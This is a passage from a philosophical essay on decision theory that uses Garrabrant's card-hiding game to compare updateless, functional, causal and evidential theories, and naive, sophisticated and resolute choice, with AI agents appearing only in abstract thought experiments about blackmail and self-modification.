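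Most of his arguments work backwards from the last trade and rely on the premise of separability, which is that nothing the agent can no longer reach affects whether an option is rational. If Bob takes Alice for a hider, she can reach only two results from her Low node. She loses nothing by showing the card and 25 cents by hiding it. The High branch is out of reach, so it cannot make hiding rational.

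One objection to the premise is that someone with circular preferences could escape the pump by resolving at the start to refuse every trade, and then sticking to that plan even when she would rather accept one. Gustafsson considers the reason she might give for sticking to it, that following the plan leaves her better off than never having made it. That comparison made sense when she adopted the plan, but when the later trade arrives, the alternative is to depart from the plan now, which she prefers. Any reasons she had for the plan have lapsed, and having once adopted it is not a new reason to follow it.

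Alice faces the same kind of choice. Before the deal, she would compare whole policies, and always hiding her card would have the lowest expected loss. Once she holds the Low card, she is comparing a loss of 25 cents if she hides it with no loss if she shows it.

She might say that she cares about not being the sort of person who gives secrets away. Gustafsson allows the description of an outcome to include anything it is rational to care about, but he doesn't think it is rational to care about honouring a past plan for its own sake, or about not having been money pumped. He argues that an opportunity is a sunk cost once it has gone.

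Mark Machina offered a counterexample to separability. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide between two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. The mother's preference seems to depend on the coin's other result, which is no longer possible. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. That difference lies on the branch the mother has reached, so she can respect separability. This reply doesn't justify Alice in hiding her card, because Alice cares only about money, and losing 25 cents is the same outcome for her whatever the reason.

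Gustafsson's case against sticking to plans does not fully refute the root view. Alice never made a plan, and on the root view she should hide because hiding is part of the best policy, whether or not she had thought of it before. To rule that out, Gustafsson needs separability, and his remarks about lapsed reasons and sunk costs make separability attractive but do not prove it.

The economist Peter Hammond built a theory of choice on a related idea. His *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) requires behaviour to be consistent in subtrees. If you cut off everything before a node and treat the rest as a complete problem, the agent should do there what it would have done in the original tree. Nobody who only had to choose between losing nothing and losing 25 cents would lose the 25 cents, so Alice should show the card.

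But Hammond also requires that the structure of the tree make no difference to which consequences the agent chooses. If Alice had to write down her whole policy before the deal, she would have the same four policies, with the same losses, as when she waits to see her card. She would write "always hide", so by this requirement she should also hide the Low card when she waits, which is the opposite of what the other requirement implies.

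The two requirements don't conflict in Hammond's own theory because his trees can't include Bob. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) gives each endpoint of a tree its own consequence and fixes the probabilities at chance nodes in advance. Root and node scores agree under those conditions, so an agent that maximises expected utility can satisfy both requirements. Hammond's theorems use this fact, so they can't be used to decide which requirement Alice should give up when she can't satisfy both.

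One reason to keep separability is that the money-pump arguments for expected utility theory depend on it. Without them, Alice needs some other reason to minimise expected loss in the first place. She could still apply the usual axioms to a single choice among policies at the root, but she could no longer defend them by showing that people who violate them can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

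### A good disposition and a rational act

Defenders of the node view can accept that hiders do better and that it is good to be a hider, but still hold that hiding is irrational. Derek Parfit made familiar the general idea that it can be rational to make yourself someone who will act irrationally, which he called rational irrationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already applied similar reasoning to Newcomb's problem in 1978. If a predictor rewards people whom it expects to choose irrationally, those people will be richer, but this doesn't make their choice rational.

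MacAskill explains the distinction with chess. Checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can set the standard for a right act without being a good guide to follow. It can also assess people's characters by the same standard as their acts, and MacAskill proposes applying expected utility to each separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would say that defecting is the right act, but that a cooperator may still be the right sort of person to be, for instance if others can tell which sort you are.

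This means that it is best for Alice to be a hider, because Bob can tell whether she is one, and also best for her to show the Low card, because she then loses less. MacAskill thinks "rational irrationality" is a misleading name for such cases, because the irrational act and the rational disposition behind it are different things.

The position is consistent, but Alice can't benefit from both halves of it. Bob will report a probability of 1/2 for a hidden card only if she would hide a Low one. If she is always rational at the Low node, by the node view's standard, she would not hide the card, and Bob knows this. Before the deal, she would even have accepted some loss to become someone who would hide it.

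Changing what the agent wants may bring the benefits of the disposition without changing the theory of rational choice, as Schwarz (2018) suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory*. People who take pride in defying blackmailers have an ordinary reason to refuse to pay, and people who care about their fellow prisoners have an ordinary reason to cooperate. Schwarz thinks that evolution could have favoured such feelings, and says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

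Alice would benefit from a dislike of revealing her cards. Suppose that showing a card feels as bad to her as losing a certain sum of money. If the sum is more than a dollar, she will hide a Low card whatever Bob expects, since hiding it never costs her more than a dollar. If the sum is between 25 cents and a dollar, she will do whatever Bob expects. If he expects her to hide Low cards, hiding one costs her 25 cents, which she prefers to showing it. If he expects her to show them, hiding one costs her a dollar, and she would rather show it. If her dislike is strong enough, Alice will therefore lose 25 cents a game, as a follower of the root view does, while still choosing at every node by what she expects at that point.

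This explains how hiding could be rational for someone, but Alice in Garrabrant's game wants only to save money, so it doesn't settle whether hiding is rational for her.

### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz and MacAskill were both writing about functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows the theory chooses as though it were choosing for every copy of its decision procedure, including the one a predictor runs, even when it has already seen how things turned out.

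In one of Schwarz's examples, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not perfectly, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks. "You are being blackmailed." You can no longer avoid the blackmail. In a later comment, he generalised that how you got into a situation is usually irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

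Alice can ask Schwarz's question about the High card. The small sum and large threat in his example matter to her case. In the card game she saves only 25 cents at the node, and a reader may feel that she can easily give it up on principle.

MacAskill gives a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box and so put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict your choices again.

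Functional decision theory tells an agent who sees the bomb in the left box to take that box and burn to death, because it compares policies by their expected loss from the root. An agent with this policy will nearly always find no bomb there and save $100. She burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases, so her policy has the lower expected loss unless she counts her death as worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

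MacAskill concludes that the theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he thinks any plausible theory should satisfy. The rule is that if you are certain about the state of the world and about what each option will give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. If Alice is sure what Bob will say about a hidden card, then under this rule she should show hers. Some people think that nobody should be completely certain of anything, but MacAskill replies that a similar rule for near-certainty would work as well.

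MacAskill's example counts against the root view only if the simulated person also saw a bomb, a detail he leaves open. A commenter on his post asked what she saw. If she saw no bomb, she would sensibly have taken the left box, and the predictor would have expected this. A real bomb would then mean that the predictor had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and even an updateless agent would take the right box.

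With that settled, I would not expect many people to choose the left box. Defenders of the root view can fairly say that the probability is too small for anyone's intuitions to weigh properly, but they still have to accept that someone who can see the bomb should take the left box.

Some other objections concern functional decision theory in particular. Schwarz complains that it requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and that no one has a good model of such suppositions. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like your decision procedure. The predictor might know only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. An agent following the theory would then treat the predictor's success as a mere correlation and ignore it.

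That last point would matter to Alice if Bob judged her only by where she came from, but Garrabrant's Bob reasons about Alice herself. Given that stipulation, a defender of the root view can set aside the impossible suppositions. Demski makes this point in his comment, where he says that the standard updateless decision theory uses is clear enough for simple games, even if harder cases remain unsolved.

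### Who ends up richer?

Supporters of functional decision theory often say that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on how you measure success. Among people who actually face the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Among people in general, those known to refuse may do better, because fewer of them receive the demand. Here are the two measures for the cases so far:

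| Problem | What the agent has seen | Better off, given what she has seen | Better off on average, from the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | A Low card | Those who show, by $0.25 | Those who hide, by $0.25 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Tails | Those who refuse, by $100 | Those who pay, by $4,950 |
| Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes | $1 million in the second box | Those who take both, by $1,000 | Those who take one, by $979,010 |
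| MacAskill's bomb | A bomb in the left box | Those who pay $100 and live | Those who take the left box, unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars |

Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should use the last column. But which agent does best still depends on the world it will live in. If someone punished followers of functional decision theory and rewarded everyone else, the engineer would be wise to build an agent that follows a different theory.

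The appeal to success is also awkward for anyone who learned it from the original version of Newcomb's problem. There the second box is closed, and again people who take only that box end up far richer on average than people who take both. You had no chance to commit yourself before the predictor acted, but if you now act as though you had, you will very probably find the million. Yudkowsky's well-known advice is that rational agents should win, so you should just take the one box and not give up the money for the sake of a theory of rationality.

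After the coin lands tails, the same advice favours refusing Omega. You would lose $100 by acting as though you had committed yourself to paying. You can instead refuse and keep the money, and you then find that you had not committed yourself. Alice can likewise show her card.

So a person can take one box in the original problem and still show a Low card, and evidential decision theory recommends both. The cases differ in what you have observed when you choose. While the box is closed, your choice is evidence about whether you will get the million. After tails, you already know that you won't get the $10,000, so nothing you do is evidence that you will.

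The reversal is awkward for people who defend hiding by saying that it wins. It doesn't refute them, since they can reply that they meant it wins on average over both outcomes of the coin toss, but they then have to explain why that average is the right one to use.

### Is either side entitled to its average?

In a separate exchange about counterfactual mugging, Demski argues that the node view is circular. Suppose an agent asks how it should act in some future situation, and measures success by its expected value in that situation. It will conclude that it should choose by expected value in that situation, which is the standard it started with. Any decision procedure could justify itself in this way. When Alice says that showing is better because it has the lower expected loss, she has already left the High branch out of the expectation.

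The root view is open to the same charge. Its defenders say that Alice should take the High branch into account because people who do so lose less on average, but that average includes the losses on the High branch. If those losses are irrelevant to someone holding a Low card, so is the average, and the defenders have given her no reason to think the losses are relevant.

The principles that each side cites in support also assume what they are meant to support. Both sides can accept Guaranteed Payoffs when the agent chooses at the root of a problem and knows exactly what each policy will bring. They disagree about applying it at the Low node, where Alice would have to disregard the High branch to follow it. Applying it there assumes the separability that it was supposed to support. Demski says that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it, and that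 we should judge agents by how well they handle that whole process. Schwarz denies this, saying that the circumstances leading to a situation are usually irrelevant.

Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. When a reader pressed him in 2019, he proposed comparing theories by their results across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose, but said he could not prove this test was better. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the debate was still at an impasse in July 2026, with both sides holding to their intuitions.

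I therefore think the charge of circularity favours neither side, though Demski believes it favours the root. He argues that we ask the question from the root, because we study decision theory before we face the problems it describes, to guide our later choices. Anyone thinking about the card game in advance has to allow for both cards, and the best rule is then to hide.

Someone who holds the node view can accept this as good advice about games she has yet to play, and can commit in advance to hiding her card in them if she knows how. But Garrabrant's Alice has already looked at her card. If she never considered the game before today, she still needs a reason to give up 25 cents.

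## The case for choosing from the root

The root view is older than Garrabrant's game. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that you should take only the full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Taking the other $1,000 would not make the million disappear, so his argument for leaving it did not rest on what taking it would cause. Nesov went further in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which he published on 19 March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Drescher's one-boxer still gets a million dollars, whereas someone who pays Omega loses $100 and would have gained only in a branch that did not happen.

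Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) introduced a rule that covers both cases and later became known as updateless decision theory.

### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm's input is everything the AI remembers and observes, and its output is the AI's decision. Any program that runs the algorithm on the same input gets the same output. Dai treats the world as a program that may run the algorithm in several places. If a predictor simulates the AI, for example, the simulation returns whatever the AI would return. The AI should therefore choose its output as though it were setting the result in all those places at once.

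Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program, and his rule tells the AI to pay because paying has the higher average payoff from the root. He adds that the AI must judge how accurate a predictor Omega is, but Omega doesn't need to be very accurate. Paying costs $50 on average, and a reward that is certain after heads is worth $5,000 on average, so paying is the better policy if Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to reward a payer than a refuser.

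The AI never updates its probabilities. It can leave a possible course of events out of its calculation only if it would never receive its present input there and nothing there depends on how it responds to that input. An inspector with a flagged pump can therefore ignore the unflagged ones. Alice can't ignore the High branch, even though she never sees a Low card there, because Bob's belief about a hidden card depends on what she would do with a Low one.

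The rule still allows the AI to learn. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the AI states the probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Someone watching would say the AI was updating on each ball, although it is only following the policy with the best average score.

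### The rule as a formula

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both Dai's original rule and the corrected version of 2010. In the corrected version, the agent calculates the expected utility of each policy f:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E).

It then picks the policy with the highest total, f*, and responds to any input x with f*(x). The symbols have the following meanings:

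- f is a policy, here a function from inputs to outputs.
- E is a list of histories, one for each program the agent cares about. Each history records everything that happens when that program runs.
- M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and leaves open how it works.
- U(E) is the utility of the whole list. The sum runs over every possible list.

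Alice can treat her game as two programs, one in which she draws a Low card and one in which she draws a High card. Her inputs are Low and High, and her outputs are "show" and "hide". Her utility is minus her loss, with each program given a weight of one half. Her prior enters the formula through those weights. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She lists her four policies.
2. She works out how each program would run under each policy. Bob knows her policy, so M gives probability 1 to a single pair of histories each time. If she always hides, Bob says 1/2 in both programs. If she shows only Low cards, he says 0 in one and 1 in the other.
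3. She calculates the expected utilities. Always hiding gives −(½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25) = −0.25. Showing only Low cards gives −(½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = −0.50, and so do the other two policies.
4. She picks always hiding as f*.
5. She looks at her card, finds that it is Low, and looks up f*(Low), which is "hide".

She first uses the card at step 5, to determine which line of the policy to follow. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

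### Why Dai had to correct it

Dai's original rule also counted what happens on every branch, but it chose one output at a time. On receiving input x, the agent compared the possible outputs y by

EU_x(y) = Σ_E M(x, y, E) × U(E),

and returned the best. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing each output in this way would end up with the best policy overall. In February 2010 he published a counterexample.

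Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and neither gets anything otherwise. Both get the money if they follow the policy of choosing A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2, or the reverse. But under the original rule, the copy that sees 1 considers only its own letter. Whether A is better than B depends on what the other copy does on seeing 2, which the rule doesn't determine. The copies might still succeed if their mathematical intuitions happened to favour the same arrangement, but this isn't guaranteed. Under the corrected rule, each copy compares whole policies, and both settle on the same one because they run the same program.

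The card game has a milder form of the same fault. Here is Alice's expected loss from the root for each combination of moves:

| | Hides a High card | Shows a High card |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a Low card | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Shows a Low card | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose Alice uses the original rule and expects that she would show a High card. If she holds a Low card, the two entries in the right-hand column are equal, so she has no reason to hide it. Likewise, if she expects that she would show a Low card, she has no reason to hide a High one. She can therefore keep showing every card, at twice the necessary loss, because changing either move alone doesn't help. She has to change both together, and she would consider that only under the corrected rule.

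The correction makes the calculation much larger. With 30 nodes and two options at each, an agent would have to compare more than a billion policies.

### Binding and blackmail

Philosophers reached a similar rule by different reasoning. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents who meet disaster only because they can't bind themselves to a plan. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. Eating each slice makes her a little better off whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule.

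Christopher Meacham rejected this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under his proposal, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do given the probabilities it started with. Before the deal, Alice would have bound herself to hide her card, so she should hide it now, even though she never bound herself. She can reach this answer without thinking of herself as a program. Meacham developed the theory independently, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes it as similar to Dai's.

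Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote that paper, argue for choosing whole policies with a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher has obtained the source code of a stock-trading AI and can predict its actions perfectly. He has a virus that, once released, would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI wires him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, the AI loses $100 million by paying and at least $150 million by refusing, so a causal decision theorist pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the AI would refuse, he doesn't release it, and the AI loses nothing.

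They add that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that decides after observing, because "do whatever is best given what you have seen" is itself a policy. The reverse is not always possible. Measured from the root, the best policy therefore never has a higher expected loss than deciding after observing, though someone who holds the node view will not accept that expected loss from the root is what matters.

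An AI that would refuse to pay the blackmailer never faces the demand, but Alice draws a Low card half the time whether or not she would hide it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction. In some problems, reasoning from an earlier standpoint makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. In others, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes exist. Someone can therefore be persuaded to choose from the root in the first type of problem and still think that Alice should show her Low card.

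Selecting a policy is also not enough by itself. In "retro blackmail", the researcher works from the AI's original source code, and the AI can modify itself after he obtains that code. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI following causal decision theory will pay up even if it selects policies, because nothing it does now can change the code he already has. To refuse, the AI must also reason that the program he is studying will reach the same conclusion it does. They credit Dai's theory with combining both ideas, but acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of the second.

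### Three choices that are easy to confuse

In 2021 several staff at MIRI, Garrabrant's institute, discussed these theories with two philosophers from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Garrabrant suggested that a decision theory has to answer three separate questions. Does the agent think of itself as an algorithm, which may be running in many places, or as one physical object? Does it evaluate its options causally or evidentially? Does it update on what it has seen?

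An agent can identify with its algorithm and still update, as in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010). Agents that follow this theory choose as though for every instance of themselves, so they cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. But they refuse to pay Omega after tails, because by then they have ruled out heads. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, asked for a case that would separate an agent that evaluates whole policies but updates from one that doesn't update at all, Demski offered counterfactual mugging.

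| Theory | What the agent treats its choice as settling | Does it update? | With an exact copy | With a Low card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What its act causes | Yes | Defects | Shows |
| Evidential | Whatever its act is evidence for | Yes | Cooperates | Shows |
| Timeless | What every instance of it does | Yes | Cooperates | Shows |
| Updateless | What every instance does after every observation | No | Cooperates | Hides |

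Commentators disagreed about where functional decision theory belongs in this table. According to Bensinger, the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares was meant to combine identifying with one's algorithm and not updating, while taking no side between causal and evidential reasoning. Carlsmith had read it as a causal theory because of its diagrams, which Bensinger said were there to make the idea easier to explain. Demski used the name more broadly, for theories that might or might not update. Garrabrant thought the paper was mostly about identifying with one's algorithm. If Bensinger is right about what the paper was meant to do, Alice should hide according to functional decision theory, but "you are your algorithm" is not enough to support that conclusion.

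The choice between causal and evidential reasoning matters less once the agent has stopped updating. Soares and Fallenstein's "evidential blackmail" shows why. An AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is one will ask the AI for $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. An evidential decision theorist who receives the request pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. From the root, the expected losses are

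- for an AI that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- for an AI that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

An evidential decision theorist who chooses from the root will therefore refuse, and a causal decision theorist refuses even after reading the message. Garrabrant said in the exchange that when neither updates, it is hard to find a case where the two still differ unless the agent's beliefs depart from the Bayesian ideal, as he said the beliefs of all actual agents do.

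### Choosing how to choose

None of this yet gives Alice a reason to follow the rule. Demski has offered one that starts from how an agent would choose its own future way of deciding:

1. An agent that is choosing how it will decide in future should pick the method with the highest expected value by its present probabilities.
2. For problems that have not yet begun, that method is to follow the policy that those probabilities favour.
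3. Therefore, an agent that is choosing how it will decide in future should pick the root view.

Causal and evidential decision theorists can accept this argument, since they need only apply their own standard to a choice of method. But it doesn't apply to Alice if she already holds a Low card. Her present probabilities give the card no chance of being High. She could adopt the root view for every game from now on, including this one, or for every game after this one. The second option saves her 25 cents and costs her nothing in later games, unless someone will judge her by what she does today. So by the standard in the first premise, she should make an exception for the card in her hand.

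### Theories that an agent would discard

Another argument is about whether an agent would keep its decision theory if it could replace it. It usually features AI systems, because an AI might be able to rewrite its own code. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page of the LessWrong wiki, observes that causal and evidential decision theorists refuse Omega when asked for the money, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An AI of either kind would have an incentive to modify itself, which the wiki considers inherently risky. The argument runs as follows:

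1. A theory is unstable if an agent that follows it would, by the theory's own standard, replace it when given the chance.
2. Causal and evidential decision theorists would replace their theories before a counterfactual mugging, so as to become people who pay.
3. An unstable theory can't be the right account of how an ideal agent decides.
4. Therefore, neither theory is the right account if the agent applies it from the node it has reached.

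A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that studying such theories is a waste of time because an AI would soon abandon them.

Defenders of the node view can reject the third premise by distinguishing a rational act from a useful disposition. But even someone who accepts the premise should ask what the agent would replace its theory with. Soares and Fallenstein work this out for a causal decision theorist who will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can't rewrite itself until after the copying, it won't do so, because the change would no longer affect the copy.

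In general, a causal decision theorist will switch to a theory that handles problems that begin after the switch but not those that began before it. In retro blackmail, the problem began when the researcher took the source code. The AI may even pay to avoid the modification that would protect it. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it expects to lose $150 million if it is bound to refuse and $100 million if it pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to remain able to pay.

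As a causal decision theorist, Alice would likewise turn herself into a hider before the deal if Bob had not yet formed his view of her. If he had already studied her, she would see no point in changing. Once she held a Low card, she would refuse to change either way, because she loses nothing by showing it. Such an agent would therefore not choose the root view for itself, since that view has her hide in all these cases. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason to design the right theory from the start rather than rely on the AI to find it.

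It is also hard to establish that one feature of an agent is stable without considering the others. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it would pass it on to its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski thinks it generally implausible that a desirable property tiles in isolation, because the argument that it does will rely on other properties of the agent, which must persist too. So even if updating makes an agent unstable in counterfactual mugging, it doesn't follow that not updating is enough to make an agent stable.

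### Is it ever too late to think ahead?

Both arguments concern problems that lie ahead, but Demski replies that there is no clear point at which an agent stops thinking ahead. Evolution or a designer has shaped every agent before it faces its first problem. He sees no difference in principle between that shaping, planning, and deliberating about how to decide. Someone who concludes that paying is the right method also won't abandon it when Omega arrives. If she reconsiders then, she will use the standard she has adopted, and by that standard she should pay.

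This is a good reply to someone who endorses hiding in advance and then drops it when the card is Low. She can't claim to have learned anything new about the game, because she always knew the card might be Low. The reply works less well against an Alice who has never considered such games. Her upbringing may have shaped her without making her a hider, and if so, she will still ask why she should act as though it had.

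Demski concedes that an agent that is still learning may refuse a few counterfactual muggings before it settles on paying, and he doesn't think anyone can call a single refusal right or wrong in absolute terms. He objects to an agent that goes on refusing forever. Garrabrant's Alice plays only once, so by this standard she might show her card without being irrational. The root view is stricter, since it requires her to hide it the first time too.

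### Policies as Savage's acts

Another argument for the root view doesn't depend on when the agent deliberates. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will rank acts as if by their expected utility. In his theory, an act is a function from states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, to consequences that it cares about. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that a policy fits this description:

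1. A coherent agent ranks Savage's acts by their expected utility.
2. A policy assigns a consequence to every state that the agent doesn't control, so it is one of Savage's acts.
3. Therefore, a coherent agent ranks policies by their expected utility.

In the card game, the states are the two cards. Always hiding assigns a loss of 25 cents to each, and showing only Low cards assigns no loss to Low and a dollar to High. "Hide the Low card" is not an act in this sense, because its consequence depends on the rest of Alice's policy. It costs her 25 cents if she would also hide a High card and nothing if she would show one. The same commenter notes that choosing separately at each exit in the absent-minded driver's problem doesn't fit Savage's conditions either.

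But Savage's theory also covers preferences given an event. We can find what Alice prefers given a Low card by taking two acts that have the same consequence if the card is High and comparing their consequences if it is Low. Losing nothing is better than losing 25 cents, so given a Low card she prefers the result of showing it. This doesn't contradict her ranking of whole policies. She would rank a policy that cost her nothing with a Low card and 25 cents with a High one above all the others, but no such policy is available to her because of Bob's inference.

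Savage's axioms therefore support both disputed comparisons, that always hiding is her best policy and that showing is better for her given a Low card. To conclude that she should hide, a defender of the root view needs the further premise that the ranking of policies still determines what she should choose once she has seen the card.

Schwarz describes this gap in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to settle on it in advance, sure of following it, and "rationally implementable" if at each point it would be rational to do what it prescribes. The argument from Savage shows that always hiding is choosable. Someone who holds the node view can accept this but deny that the plan is implementable after a Low card. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* looks for the missing premise outside decision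 theory, in something like cooperation with one's past self. On that account, Alice should hide because, before she saw her card, she would have wanted her later self to hide.

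## Views in between: commitment, resolve and partial updatelessness

Before the deal, Alice wants her later self to hide a Low card, but if she knows that she will choose from the node, she also knows that she will show it. Several writers accept that agents face such conflicts and look for ways to manage them without fully adopting the root view.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists first studied such conflicts in people whose wishes change over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what someone should do who expects to abandon the plan that now looks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has the example of a worker who always means to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more small indulgence. Strotz's answer was that such a person should bind his future self if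 he can, and otherwise pick the best plan among those he will actually follow. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another response, which is to make the best plan and stick to it. The literature now distinguishes three kinds of chooser:

- A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and doesn't foresee that she will depart from it when her preferences change.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each later node, and adopts the best plan that she would carry out.
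- A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and carries it out, even at nodes where she would otherwise prefer to do something else.

Unlike the worker, Alice keeps the same aim throughout, and only her information changes. But her ranking still reverses if she scores her choice from the node.

Suppose first that nobody offers her a way to bind herself. A naive Alice plans to hide her card and expects to lose 25 cents. If the card is Low, she changes her mind and shows it. If it is High, she hides it and expects Bob to say 1/2, but Bob knows she would have shown a Low card, so he says 1. A sophisticated Alice foresees that she will show a Low card, so she doesn't plan to hide it. She loses as much as the naive Alice but isn't surprised. A resolute Alice hides either card.

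Suppose that before the deal a neighbour offers to lock Alice's card in a drawer, unseen, until Bob has spoken, and that Bob will know if she accepts. The sophisticated Alice accepts, and would even pay for the service. The naive Alice expects to hide her card anyway, so she sees no use for the drawer and wouldn't pay a cent for it. The resolute Alice doesn't need the drawer, because she will keep her card hidden without it.

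| Alice's way of choosing | What she does with a Low card if there is no drawer | Average loss without the drawer | Average loss when the neighbour offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Shows it, against her plan | $0.50 | $0.50 if she refuses it |
| Sophisticated | Shows it, as she expected | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Resolute | Hides it, as planned | $0.25 | $0.25 |

The neighbour has to make his offer early. If he waits until a sophisticated Alice holds a Low card, she will turn him down, because the drawer would then cost her 25 cents.

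Real people seem to be poor at foreseeing their own reversals. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, an experimental study of people whose plans and later preferences conflict, found that most were naive or resolute, with the naive slightly more common, and that very few were sophisticated. This raises a difficulty for resolute players, though it doesn't show which way of choosing is right. Resolve helps Alice only to the extent that Bob can recognise it. Suppose a less perceptive Bob knows only that Alice is as likely to be naive as resolute. He will then give a hidden card a probability of 2/3 of being High, so hiding one costs about 44 cents. The resolute Alice loses that sum with either card, while the naive Alice loses it only with a High one, for an average of about 22 cents.

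### Binding oneself where possible

One compromise, drawn from sophisticated choice, is that an agent should bind itself when it can and otherwise choose from the node it has reached. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this position in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, using their story of Eve, who loses Eden if she eats infinitely many slices of Satan's apple.

They argue that planning to take a million slices and then stop doesn't help her if she can revise the plan. After the millionth slice, the next one is still worth having, so she has a compelling reason to change the plan. They conclude that if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every slice, and so to lose Eden.

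To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and his co-authors replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve. He can't affect what the others say, so he should recommend taking slice 37, and every other adviser should reason likewise. An evidential decision theorist might tell him to refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers refuse too. Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists and reject that reason. They see nothing irrational in Eve's choices and attribute her fate to her inability to bind herself.

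On this view, Alice should use the drawer if the neighbour offers it in time. Otherwise, she should show a Low card and accept an average loss of 50 cents.

Alice can benefit from a drawer that sometimes fails. If it lets her show one Low card in ten, her expected loss is about 26.3 cents, as long as Bob knows how reliable it is. Binding has to be extremely reliable to help Eve, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. If she still had a tiny, independent chance of taking each later slice, she would almost certainly end up taking infinitely many.

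Alice with a Low card also has no disaster to explain, because she loses nothing by showing it. She loses a dollar because she cannot bind herself, but only when her card is High. Eve's choices, by contrast, get her expelled from Eden in the same world in which she makes them.

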